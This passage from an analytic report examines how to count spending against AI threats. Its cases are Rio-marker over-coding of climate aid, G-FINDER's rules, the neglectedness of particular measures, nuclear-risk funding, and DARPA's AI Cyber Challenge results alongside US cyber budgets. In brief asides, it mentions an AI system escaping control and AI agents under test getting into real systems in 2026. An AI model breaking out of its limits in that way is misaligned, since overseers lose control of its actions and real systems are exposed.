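Pandemics raise the same difficulty with much larger sums. The summary of 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* gives estimates of US biodefence spending of $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026, and cites an estimate of around $130 billion for worldwide spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks. It adds that work on the most catastrophic pandemics remains especially neglected, but does not estimate its share of the spending. If 1% of the $130 billion counts as work on the worst pandemics, the total is $1.3 billion, and if 0.1% counts, it is $130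 million. That difference changes the neglectedness score by two points on 80,000 Hours' scale.

### What happened when donors tagged climate aid

The main objection to counting by relevance is that whoever controls a budget has a reason to overstate its relevance if they get credit for it. Climate aid provides a test, because rich countries have tagged aid projects by relevance for over 25 years.

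The tags are the Rio markers of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Since 1998 the main donor governments, which make up its Development Assistance Committee, have scored each project 2 if climate is its principal objective, 1 if it is a significant objective among others, and 0 if it is neither. At first the climate marker covered only mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions or absorbing the gases). A separate marker for adaptation (coping with the effects of climate change) has produced data since 2010. Donors score their own projects, and the OECD checks the scores only occasionally.

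Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, read the titles and descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as adaptation for 2012. Of these, 3,444 (66%) did not explicitly target adaptation, and another 439 had descriptions too thin to judge. Donors had claimed $10.1 billion of adaptation aid, but the researchers could confirm $2.35 billion. They rejected, for example, the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue. Every donor except Canada had scored more than half of its projects higher than their descriptions justified.

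Other studies found similar rates. According to Weikmans and colleagues, a 2008 study of a random sample of 115,031 aid activities found that donors had over-coded 70% of those they reported as climate-related. A 2012 study published by Germanwatch rejected the adaptation label for 65% of the 6,107 activities that carried it for 2010.

The share of wrongly marked projects depends on how strictly the checkers read the rule. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, searched 636,962 aid activities of 21 donors for climate keywords, then checked the results by hand. Donors had marked 10,414 of the activities as climate-relevant, including earthquake safety, tobacco control and a film festival. About 31% of the marked projects were clearly marked wrongly. Adding those with descriptions too vague to check raises the figure to 59%. If only mitigation counts,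 as the marker officially required, 73% were wrongly marked or unproven.

Some of this is carelessness. Weikmans and colleagues point to hurried coding by administrative staff and confusion between climate adaptation and environmental protection. But Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that political factors systematically affected the coding. They had expected governments to exaggerate more when voters cared about the environment, because false claims were hard to detect. In their published article, they linked over-coding to the strength of green parties in parliament and to press coverage of climate policy.

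Relabelling can also look like growth. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, argued in 2020 that much of the recent increase in aid marked as climate mitigation came from relabelling rather than new activities.

Weikmans and colleagues acknowledge that donors' officials may have known more about the projects than the short public descriptions reveal, so some rejected projects may have been genuine. They also had the resources for only one round of coding. The OECD objected that earlier studies relied on keywords, which cannot capture every kind of climate project, and counted projects, which gives a tiny grant the same weight as a $100 million one. The 2017 study avoided both problems by reading every description and adding up the money, and its result was no more favorable to the donors.

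This is strong evidence against letting budget holders tag their own money. But a Rio marker is itself a label, so the same evidence counts against trusting labels. A count of marked projects would have included thousands of irrelevant ones. It would also have missed many relevant ones, since Michaelowa and Michaelowa found 12,238 unmarked projects with some relation to climate policy, nearly three times the 4,321 marked projects they could confirm. Most of the unmarked projects were for adaptation, which the marker did not officially cover at the time. Even among mitigation projects, donors had left the marker off more than half of the relevant ones.

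Those who count AI safety spending would have different incentives. A government that wants to show it takes AI seriously has a reason to label existing programmes as AI safety, while an organisation that raises money by arguing that its field is neglected has a reason to leave them out of its count.

### The rules of a stricter survey

G-FINDER, a survey of spending on neglected disease research, shows how to count work outside a field's label under strict rules. Policy Cures Research, which runs the survey, publishes the rules in its *Neglected Disease R&D Scope* (2023). An expert committee set three criteria: a disease must disproportionately affect people in low- and middle-income countries, new products must be needed, and the market must be too small to attract private research.

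General-purpose research is hard to classify, as it is in AI. A new way of delivering vaccines could help against both malaria and diseases of rich countries. Policy Cures Research counts such work only if public, philanthropic or non-profit organisations do it, if it is not directed at one disease or product, and if it aims at cheaper, faster or more user-friendly technology for places with few resources. The results of research on adjuvants, the substances that strengthen a vaccine's effect, must also be accessible to organisations that develop products for neglected diseases. It excludes company spending on general vaccine platforms, even if that work later proves useful.

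When a product serves both rich and poor countries, G-FINDER counts only part of its cost. For pneumonia vaccines that cover strains from both, it includes only costs specific to poorer countries, such as trials and registration there. The share, s, therefore comes from the project's accounts instead of a guessed percentage. In effect, G-FINDER gives each activity a weight of one if it passes the rules and zero otherwise.

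The drawback is that the survey leaves out a lot of useful work. Policy Cures Research (2025) states that it does not try to capture all neglected-disease research, and lists significant and important investments it excludes, including research on health systems and human behaviour. The survey also excludes routine disease surveillance and the delivery of health programmes. Its total is therefore a lower bound on effort against the diseases, and a donor who mistook it for the whole would overestimate how neglected they are.

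The rules also change as circumstances do. In 2014 Policy Cures Research decided that dengue vaccines had a commercial market and removed them from the survey, including the sums reported for earlier years, which keeps the series comparable. In 2021 it loosened a rule on hepatitis C vaccines, because the old restriction excluded almost all early-stage research and there was little or no commercial activity to keep out. The rules are also stricter for some diseases than for others. The definition for emerging infectious diseases has very few restrictions, according to Policy Cures Research's *About the survey*.

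A comparable rule for AI threats might count general research on software security only if its results are open and it is meant for organisations that cannot pay for protection. That would exclude most of what large firms spend on protecting themselves. A donor may want that, if the firms would spend the money anyway and keep the benefits. But if the question is how well protected society is, the firms' spending should count.

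### One budget under several threats

Spending outside the "AI safety" label can help against more than one threat. Patching a hospital's software protects it from criminals who use AI, and perhaps also from an AI system that has escaped control. A donor looking at each threat separately is right to count the patching under both, since protection against one attacker does not use up protection against the other. But adding the two totals to get society's spending on AI safety would count the same dollars twice.

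When separate parts of a budget pay for different things, such as 60% for fraud detection alone and 40% for network security alone, the shares must not add up to more than 100%. Analysts who set weights for different threats separately can easily exceed that total without noticing.

The Rio markers ran into the problem because donors use them to tag projects for biodiversity and desertification as well as climate. One project can have all four markers as a principal objective, and donors can then count its full cost up to four times against different promises. The full cost counts even if only one component is relevant. To correct for this, many donors scale down the cost they report for projects where climate is only a significant objective, but Weikmans and colleagues report that the coefficients range from 0 to 100%, so two governments could fund identical projects and one could report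 nothing and the other the full cost.

G-FINDER lists funding that it cannot assign to one disease in separate categories, such as core funding for organisations that work on several diseases. This avoids counting the same money under each disease or making up a split. A count of AI spending could do the same, and publish the funding that covers several threats beside the totals for each threat.

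The two halves of the formula can also overlap. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants already appear in a labelled total. If some of that money pays for cyber defence and an analyst also includes it in a cyber defence budget, the formula counts it twice, once at full weight and once at the outside weight.

### Keeping a weighted count honest

These cases suggest several safeguards. The first is to have someone other than the budget holders do the scoring. Weikmans and colleagues propose that the donor, the recipient country and an international committee should all approve a claim. AI threats have no obvious equivalent of a recipient country, but independent reviewers are possible. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* describes statisticians and consultants who check climate markers and neither have to meet the politicians' spending targets nor report to anyone who does. Having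 two people score each budget separately would also show how much the weights depend on personal opinion.

Rules also help, as long as they are written before scoring starts and address the difficult cases. Germanwatch's study listed unclear definitions, hurried procedures and politics among the reasons for miscoding. The rules should cover what to do with a budget that nobody can assess. Michaelowa and Michaelowa put such cases in a separate category, so readers can see how much the result depends on them.

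The weights should be ranges. A donor who sees a weight of 1.5% may take it for a measurement, although in the example above it could plausibly be anything from 0.2% to 12%. Publishing a range for each of the three factors, and noting when the direction is in doubt, is more informative.

The organisations that answer the G-FINDER survey vary from year to year, so to compare funding over time, Policy Cures Research (2023) also calculates "participation-adjusted" changes from a fixed set of participants. An AI count could similarly follow a fixed list of budget lines with fixed weights, so that renaming an old programme would not count as new spending.

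None of these safeguards helps much with carry-over or direction. Reviewers of the Rio markers mainly had to decide what a project was about, which they could often do from its description. A budget document may show that an agency bought malware scanners, but not how well they work against AI-written malware.

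## The case for judging particular measures instead of whole threats

A third view of outside spending is that donors should judge particular measures, such as a malware scanner, instead of whole threats. A technician can test how well a scanner handles AI-written malware, even if nobody can do the same for a whole security budget. People who hold this view think total spending against a threat is a poor guide to where the next dollar should go, whether it counts only money labelled "AI safety" or every relevant budget, because a well-funded problem can include a useful measure that nobody funds.

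Linda Linsefors and Amber Dawn Ace (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, propose measuring neglectedness by the people or dollars that go to a particular solution instead of a whole problem. They point out that 80,000 Hours already slips into doing this when it gives mass immunisation of children, a solution to the problem of disease, as its example of a crowded opportunity. If charities spent the same money on worse ways of fighting disease, disease would look just as crowded, but vaccination would be excellent to fund.

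They also use the example of nuclear war. They estimate that hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Only a small fraction of that amount goes to ways of surviving a nuclear winter, such as the work of ALLFED, a nonprofit that researches foods people could produce without sunlight. That research could save many people from starving if a nuclear winter happened.

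A made-up example shows what total spending hides. Suppose a threat receives $1 billion a year, split among three measures, each with the logarithmic returns described earlier and its own value of k.

| Where the money goes | Current funding | k | Share of the threat that an extra $100,000 removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | $900 million | 0.1 | 0.0011% |
| Measure B | $99 million | 0.02 | 0.0020% |
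| Measure C | $1 million | 0.001 | 0.0095% |
| All three, in present proportions | $1 billion | 0.121 | 0.0012% |

A donor who knows only the total gets the answer in the last row. That answer is correct for someone who gives 90% of their money to measure A, but few donors would choose to do that. A dollar given to measure C now does more than eight times as much good as a dollar given to measure A, although C could never solve much of the problem. That advantage ends once C has $9 million, when another dollar does no more good there than it would for A. Donors therefore need to know how much money a measure can use well, in addition to how much it already has.

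### Why nobody funds a measure

Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* is an example of a search for a neglected measure. The organisation, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, divided nuclear work into measures that act before the first use of a nuclear weapon, such as disarmament and non-proliferation, and measures that act after it, such as keeping a small nuclear war from growing, civil defence and emergency food. Its researchers went through the nuclear grants in a database of peace and security funding. Even with doubtful cases counted as "after", at most one thirtieth of the philanthropic money went to that category. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, said he would be surprised if the share were that large.

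Founders Pledge suggests that the ratio could indicate a large multiplier for donors. But a thirtyfold gap in funding means a thirtyfold gap in returns only if the neglected measures could do as much good as all the others combined.

Funding within the neglected group is also uneven. The grants that Founders Pledge classed as clearly "after" add up to about $13.5 million. Of this, about $8 million went to Rutgers University for research on the effects of nuclear war, and about $4.5 million went to work on emergency food. Only one of these grants, for $400,000, funded research on controlling escalation, which Founders Pledge considers especially important. So a donor who gave to the best-known "after" project because "after" measures were neglected could still miss the more neglected work on escalation.

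Neglect is a good sign only if others have ignored a measure for bad reasons, as 80,000 Hours also warns. Founders Pledge lists eight possible reasons in the nuclear case. Some have little to do with whether the work would succeed, such as funders seeing disarmament as an end in itself or fearing that paying for bunkers would make them look like warmongers. Others matter a great deal, such as the possibility that a nuclear war can't be controlled, or that planning for one might make leaders more willing to fight. Founders Pledge replies that nobody knows whether limiting a war is harder than preventing one, which is fair, but that leaves the returns unknown too. It also lists analysts' possible reluctance to do the work as a cause of neglect, but this would also be a practical obstacle, because donors can't fund research that nobody is willing to do.

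The forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* turns this worry into a general criticism. Suppose two measures look equally promising to a donor, and one receives $10 million and the other $100 million. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar seems to be worth ten times as much for the one with less funding. But if other funders gave more to the better-funded one because they knew it was ten times as promising, the next dollar is worth the same for both. In the extreme case, where all other donors are well informed and share the donor's values, they move money until the next dollar is worth the same for every funded measure. Any measure that receives nothing is then worse than the funded ones, so neglect is a bad sign.

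Real donors are far less well informed than that. The post acknowledges this and claims only that the link between neglect and impact weakens as other funders become better informed and closer in values. This weakening is probably a more serious problem for measures than for whole threats. A commenter on Linsefors and Ace's essay who worked in biotechnology gave the example of a company that makes sensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to specific targets. The company has almost no competitors if one counts only aptamer sensors, but a great many if one counts every way to run the same laboratory test. Likewise, a security tool that nobody funds may be one that engineers have passed over for something better.

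The post recommends looking for a reason for neglect that is unrelated to impact, above all a difference in values. A bank will pay for software that reduces its own fraud losses, but it gains much less from protecting other banks' customers. Someone who cares about all the victims equally therefore has reason to expect too little spending on that protection, without assuming that the bank is foolish.

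The author also doubts that returns always diminish. Competing firms tend to grow until they have used up any gains from size, because a firm with falling costs can undercut its rivals. A research field whose returns would rise with more money can rarely attract it this way, because its donors may never find out. Political measures can also have thresholds, since winning over a few more legislators achieves nothing if the bill still falls short of a majority. So a donor who spreads money thinly over neglected measures may get nothing from any of them.

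### What government money and philanthropic money buy

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge estimated that philanthropists spent about $32 million a year on nuclear risk after the MacArthur Foundation, the largest funder, left the field. He compared this with the $100 million budget of the film *Oppenheimer*. The comparison leaves out governments, which spend far more than any foundation on preventing nuclear war.

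An online exchange about how AI risk compares with nuclear risk considered which spending should count. One participant compared total spending from all sources, about $4 billion a year for nuclear risk and $114 million for AI safety. A critic objected that government and philanthropic dollars are not interchangeable, because governments, firms and foundations can each do things the others can't. Government spending on nuclear risk is large, but civil society has almost no money for it. The critic said that many obvious things remain undone, and therefore expected additional philanthropic money to be quite effective. The critic also called the government figure a wild guess, and thought that a similar guess for AI could run into the billions if it included the officials who regulate technology.

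The other participant agreed that the two kinds of money differ, but thought this only weakened the comparison. They argued that if two problems receive equally little from philanthropists, the one that also receives little from governments should still be more pressing. Every problem contains some neglected measures, and there might be good reasons nobody had taken up the obvious projects. The participant asked why governments had not funded those projects if they were so valuable. On this view, the critic had shown that philanthropists neglected nuclear risk, but not that their money would bring high returns.

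The critic answered that governments cannot pay for some of the most valuable work, because it consists of challenging, advising and lobbying them. This is a good explanation of why governments had not funded it. It also reverses the usual effect of a large outside budget, since the more money an agency controls, the more there is to gain by improving how it spends that money. Suppose a $2 million research project has a 5% chance of persuading an agency to move $500 million to something twice as useful. The expected gain is worth $25 million of the agency's present spending, more than twelve times the project's cost. With a 0.2% chance, the gain is worth $1 million, and the donor would have done better to fund more of what the agency already does, if that were possible.

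Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on the size of that chance. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, recommends using policy advocacy to influence government budgets. Matthew Gentzel of Longview Philanthropy, who reviewed the guide, cites Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American programme that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons after the Cold War. He says philanthropists drew early attention to the problem and governments then paid for the solution. The programme succeeded, but one famous success doesn't show how often such efforts fail.

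Even money for the same subject can buy different things. The US military's Strategic Command plans for what happens after a first nuclear strike, so it nominally works on the measures that philanthropists neglect. Acton told Founders Pledge that the command looks at them through "a warfighting lens" and that its officers are not necessarily trained in the psychology of escalation. Founders Pledge could not estimate how much the government spends on this planning because of secrecy. Acton saw the military's interest as a reason for outsiders to work on the subject, because it is easier to change a policy that officials are already thinking about.

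### Where one problem ends and another begins

Totals also depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, combating malaria looks more pressing than global health, and improving health in Kenya looks more impressive than improving it in Costa Rica. 80,000 Hours sees nothing wrong with either result, but notes that someone who wanted to could make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently.

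Narrowing the definition does no harm if the analyst narrows everything else to match. In the discussion of Linsefors and Ace's essay, a commenter imagined a programme that gives the same amount of cash to everyone in a country of a billion people. Cash for one town of 1,000 people is a million times more neglected than cash for the whole country, but it also does a million times less good. The two cancel out, as they should, since a dollar helps equally in either place. The error is to pair the town's funding with the country's need. Comparing grants for detecting cloned voices with the harm from all fraud makes the same mistake.

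Malaria is different because it is a better opportunity than the average health problem, so narrowing the category to malaria reveals a real difference. But one can keep narrowing. Another commenter went from international development to global health, then to malaria, malaria nets, and finally malaria nets in one village. People usually call the early items problems and the later ones solutions, but the commenter thought one could draw the line anywhere, because a problem is just a cluster of solutions that are useful to plan for together.

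The boundaries of AI safety spending can also be stretched. A third commenter observed that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had operating expenses of $203 billion in 2022. One could count all of that as AI safety spending, since the company wants to avoid ending the world and programmers spend their working lives trying to make code do what they want. Another participant replied that the work of people worried about AI catastrophe differs vastly from that of randomly chosen Google employees. That is surely right, but it's a judgement about the content of the work, which can't be made from a company's total spending.

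The five AI threats are also clusters of this kind. An analyst who splits manipulation and fraud into cloned-voice calls, fake investment sites and political persuasion will get three smaller totals, and at least one will probably look neglected.

### Choosing where to look

Judging particular measures requires a list of them, with what each costs, who already funds it and what it could achieve. Linsefors and Ace admit that there are more solutions than problems, that solutions are harder to list and that the list can't include those nobody has thought of. Single entries are also easy to get wrong. Linsefors and Ace describe preserving rainforests as a neglected measure against climate change, with only a few organisations working on it. A commenter replied that this was factually wrong, since almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions of this kind.

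Founders Pledge's search was more careful, but it covered one field and made a single distinction within it. The search required reading many grant descriptions, and Founders Pledge says that some grants may be mislabelled or missing. The published list has two entries for a $500,000 grant to the University of California at Berkeley, with the same description, so one may be a duplicate. A similar search for five AI threats would mean going through government and company budgets, which give much less detail about individual projects than grant databases do.

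Judging particular measures can greatly increase what a donor achieves. According to 80,000 Hours' *The best solutions are far more effective than others*, the best interventions in an area often achieve over 10 times as much as the average one for the same resources, and sometimes 100 times as much. But 80,000 Hours argues in *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* that the choice of problem probably matters most. If so, a donor who searches thoroughly in a poorly chosen area may achieve less than one who makes an ordinary choice in a better area.

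Two commenters on Linsefors and Ace's essay disagreed about how much the choice of measure matters, using global poverty as the example. One estimated that giving cash to the world's poorest people does about 100 times as much good as spending the money on consumption in a rich country, and that malaria nets do at least 1,000 times as much. Choosing whom to help would then multiply the benefit by 100, and choosing nets over cash would multiply it by at least another 10. The other commenter recalled comparisons in which some health programmes for poor countries did 100 times as much good as others. Both figures are weak evidence about AI threats, where hardly anyone has measured the results of any programme.

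A total is still useful for deciding where to search first, because a charity evaluator with a small staff cannot investigate every measure in every field. GiveWell began with several cause areas, including equal opportunity in the United States, and took a few years to conclude that areas other than global health and development did not justify more research. Twenty people working on a threat have probably left promising things untried, but if thousands work on it, a donor should expect to search for longer or to need special knowledge of what they have missed.

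80,000 Hours thinks it sensible to compare interventions directly where there is evidence on their results. It developed its problem scores partly for work such as political advocacy and original research, where nobody can say in advance what a given sum will achieve. Much work on AI threats is similarly hard to predict.

Totals also stay useful for longer. One commenter noted that a person can prepare for a problem area 5, 10 or even 20 years ahead, but the best solutions within it will usually change too much to prepare for that early. That stability matters less to a donor making a grant this year, who has more need to know whether a particular project already has the money it can use.

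## Cyber defence: how much general security work helps against AI-enabled attacks

Of the four kinds of outside spending, cyber defence is probably the easiest to test, because testers can check whether a flaw in a program still lets an attacker in. Between 2023 and 2025 the US government paid for a public contest in which AI systems had to find and fix such flaws without human help. The contest produced figures on cost, speed and error, which are rarely available for ordinary security spending.

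### The AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge. Each team built a "cyber reasoning system", software that searches programs for flaws and writes fixes. The targets were open-source programs that banks, hospitals and utilities depend on. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final.

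The contest did not carry the "AI safety" label, so the existing counts leave it out. But its content fits the threat well. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, cited attackers' growing use of AI as one reason defenders needed the technology.

Several organisations shared the cost. ARPA-H, the health research counterpart to DARPA, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the systems into use, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for their language models, and Microsoft donated cloud computing for the semifinal.

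| Prize money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Semifinal, August 2024: seven teams at $2 million each | $14 million |
| Final, August 2025: $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Extra prizes for putting the systems to use in real software | $1.4 million |
| Sum | $23.9 million |

The announced totals are higher. DARPA (2024) promised $29.5 million in prizes before it added the extra $1.4 million, and Woeste's *Hack to the Future* puts the total at $30.5 million. The semifinal and final account for $22.5 million, which leaves $7 million of DARPA's original figure unexplained. That money may have gone to small businesses, which had their own entry track. All these figures cover only prizes, not DARPA's costs of organising the contest.

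### How the systems found and fixed flaws

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *SoK*. They had the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems, and they talked with the teams. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so their praise for the winner deserves some caution.

In the final, each system ran for about 143 hours with no human intervention allowed. The organisers set 53 tasks based on real projects, such as the file-transfer tool curl. Some tasks required searching a whole program, and others only a recent change to one. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on historical ones, so that a language model could not reproduce a memorised answer.

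A system earned up to two points for proving a flaw was real with an input that triggered it, and up to six for a patch that removed it. It could also earn a point for judging whether someone else's bug report was valid, and more for correctly linking findings about the same flaw. Proofs, patches and judgements lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. A patch counted only if it stopped every triggering input that any team or the organisers had for that flaw.

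To discourage guessing, the organisers multiplied each task's score by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right half the time lost about 6%.

All seven systems relied on fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. Most teams also used language models in two ways. A model read the code, picked out suspicious passages and wrote short scripts that generated inputs to reach them. When those inputs didn't cause a crash, the fuzzer could alter them further and sometimes find one that did.

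The systems gave a model the crash report and the relevant code, and the model proposed a patch. They then rebuilt the program and checked that the input no longer triggered the crash, and nearly all of them also ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model got the error message and tried again.

### What they achieved

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results for the seven systems, which found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, although the maintainers of one program had already found and fixed one of the C flaws in the meantime. The teams produced 11 patches for the unplanted flaws, all in Java. Patches took 45 minutes on average.

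The share of planted flaws that teams found is reported as both 77% and 86%. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, programme manager Carney's slides for the award ceremony, gives 77% (54 of 70). The organisers later determined that only 63 flaws had been planted, so DARPA corrected its announcement to 86% (54 of 63). DARPA also writes that teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found.

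Counts of the real flaws differ too. Zhang and colleagues list 25, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste, of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges security reviews, reports that engineers reproduced 27. Some of those were not security problems by the projects' own standards. For example, the document-processing project Apache POI warns users to expect any kind of error when it opens a file, so an input that only causes an error does not count.

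The cost of about $152 per successful task probably leaves out cloud computing, unless the organisers counted duplicate submissions as successes. Carney defines a success as a proof, a patch, a judged report or a linked set of findings. He puts the teams' total spending in the final at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. The points that Zhang and colleagues tabulate imply roughly 400 to 650 scoring submissions. That works out to $550 to $900 per success for total spending, or about $125 to $205 for language models alone, and the $152 figure falls within the second range.

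Companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting flaws, according to DARPA, so even $900 would be cheap compared with the largest rewards. But companies pay those rewards for verified findings in live products, while much of the contest's output was repairs to flaws the organisers had planted.

### What decided the contest

Team Atlanta, which included Georgia Tech and Samsung Research, won the contest with 392.8 points, ahead of the security firms Trail of Bits (219.4) and Theori (210.7). Much of its lead came from staying online. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third of the seven phases, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Another team's system produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed.

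The scoring also penalised inaccurate submissions. Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties, but fewer than half of its submissions were accurate. Without the deduction, it would have won second place and $1.5 million more in prize money.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary tools on the same flaws. A standard fuzzer found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. They gave the crashing inputs to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding assistant, which correctly patched 33. A simple agent built for the task correctly patched 31. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

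The competing systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. AI contributed to at least some of these finds, since one team that had added only language models to basic fuzzing found several of them. Some of the flaws could be reached only with a file in a complicated format. Random changes almost never produce such a file, but a model can work out the format from the code.

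The patching results were weaker. Human reviewers found that 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, as were 26 of the other agent's 57. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by putting a fixed limit on the number of repetitions in an infinite loop. The best two teams did better, with about 80% of their patches accurate, but two others were below a third.

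Running the two agents cost $341 in model fees, but reviewing their patches took two person-weeks, which costs far more at any ordinary salary. A cost per task that excludes human review is therefore a poor guide to the price of a repair that a maintainer can trust.

### What happened to the tools

Finalists had to release their systems as open source to collect their prizes, and all seven have done so. However, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes all seven as "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them. The systems ran on large clusters of rented computers with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, which volunteers who maintain small programs don't have. Chin and colleagues built a common framework to make the systems easier to run.

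The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now hosts that framework and FuzzingBrain, one of the finalist systems, and a third tool is due to join them. According to Woeste, FuzzingBrain has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36. Team Atlanta used the new framework to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and nine of the flaws had fixes. A third team reported 22 more, 12 of them in or around the Linux kernel.

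These 109 flaws are several times the number of real flaws that the systems found in the contest. The $30.5 million prize pot works out to almost $680,000 for each of the 45 known fixes. That is a poor return if no more fixes follow, but the tools still exist, and the next fix should cost far less. Much of the contest's value therefore depends on whether someone keeps paying to run the tools.

### The budgets next to it

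The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends the US government's civilian networks and helps the operators of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure defend theirs. Its annual budget was roughly $3 billion when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to *Homeland Security*, a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the bill for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, gave it $2.6 billion.

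The administration asked for slightly more than $2 billion for CISA for fiscal 2027. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) reports the cut as either $707 million or $361 million, because budget documents appear to start from different baselines. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA's own request would cut $386 million and 867 jobs, end the agency's election security work and reduce the number of advisers around the country. These are still proposals. Congress had not passed any regular spending bills for 2027 when the fiscal year began in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026).

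About 1,000 people, nearly a third of the workforce, left CISA in the first months of Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. CISA has since started hiring again. In late November 2026 the White House announced that the agency had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*.

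| US budget | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | $2.6 billion | slightly over $2 billion |
| Cybersecurity at all civilian agencies | $12.5 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Military cyberspace activities | $15.1 billion | $20.5 billion |

The civilian figures come from FedScoop and probably include most of CISA's money, so adding the first two rows would probably count that money twice. The Pentagon wants about $5.4 billion more, according to MeriTalk, while the civilian agencies would lose about $230 million.

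Other governments also have security budgets. Private companies very likely spend more than any of them, and this spending protects the companies' own networks and, to a lesser extent, their customers and suppliers.

### Separating defence from offence

The military total covers attacks on other countries' networks as well as the defence of American ones. Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* puts $5.4 billion of the 2026 request under "cyberspace operations", a heading that includes both kinds of work and $1.3 billion for the teams that carry out Cyber Command's missions. The published headings do not show how much of the $5.4 billion is for attack.

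Cyber Command's AI request is also mixed, covering intelligence gathering and both offensive and defensive operations. The command has asked for $138 million for AI in 2027, an increase of 2,660%, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). This implies a budget of about $5 million the year before. The request is nearly six times the itemised prizes of the AI Cyber Challenge, the one programme known to have produced patches. Counting all of it as protection against AI-enabled attacks would make that programme a small part of the total.

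Offensive work can make the threat worse. An agency that discovers a flaw and keeps it secret for its own use leaves everyone else exposed to it, and AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Offensive teams also learn how attackers operate, which helps defenders if the teams share what they learn. Without figures on how many flaws such agencies report and how many they keep secret, it is uncertain whether offensive work helps or harms defence overall. It is safer to leave the $5.4 billion out and count the remaining $9.7 billion of the military budget as defence. Adding the civilian budget gives about $22 billion for 2026.

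### How far ordinary security carries over

Much of that money buys protection that works the same way whoever is attacking. Once maintainers have fixed a flaw, neither a person nor an AI system can use it. Backups help a hospital recover whether or not the attacker used a language model to get in, and limits on which systems each staff account can reach help in either case. AI agents under test also got into real systems during 2026, so ordinary security is somewhat relevant to loss of control.

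Other defences help less against AI-enabled attacks. Software that recognises known malicious programs is weaker against an attacker who can easily generate new ones, and training staff to spot clumsy emails helps less when a model writes fluent ones. Nobody has published a breakdown of security budgets along these lines. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) sorts civilian cyber spending by agency and by a standard list of security functions, and neither shows how much of that spending would help against AI-enabled attacks.

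The contest gives a rough idea of how much general security work helps with one activity, finding flaws. The ordinary fuzzer found 54% of the planted flaws, which defenders could have removed without AI. The competing systems found another 35%, which an attacker with similar tools could find but a defender with only a fuzzer could not. In Java, that share was 61%.

These shares come from an artificial sample. The organisers made many of the C flaws easy to find in order to test patching, and this makes the fuzzer look more effective than it is. The teams also used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since surpassed. Both facts suggest that ordinary tools now cover less of what an AI-equipped attacker can find than the contest results imply.

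Results improved quickly between rounds. In the semifinal the systems found 37% of planted flaws and patched 25%, and an average patch took two hours, compared with 45 minutes in the final. Not all of the improvement came from better technology, because the organisers also relaxed two rules for the final. Semifinal teams had much tighter computing limits and could submit a patch only for a flaw they had triggered themselves.

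Speed may matter more than coverage. The government now requires its agencies to fix certain particularly dangerous flaws within three days, but an AI system that can find and prove a flaw within hours still gives an attacker a long head start, although turning a crash into a working break-in takes further work. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they already know about. OSS-Fuzz, a free service that tests open-source programs, had already detected one of the real flaws that the contest systems found, but the affected project had not fixed it.

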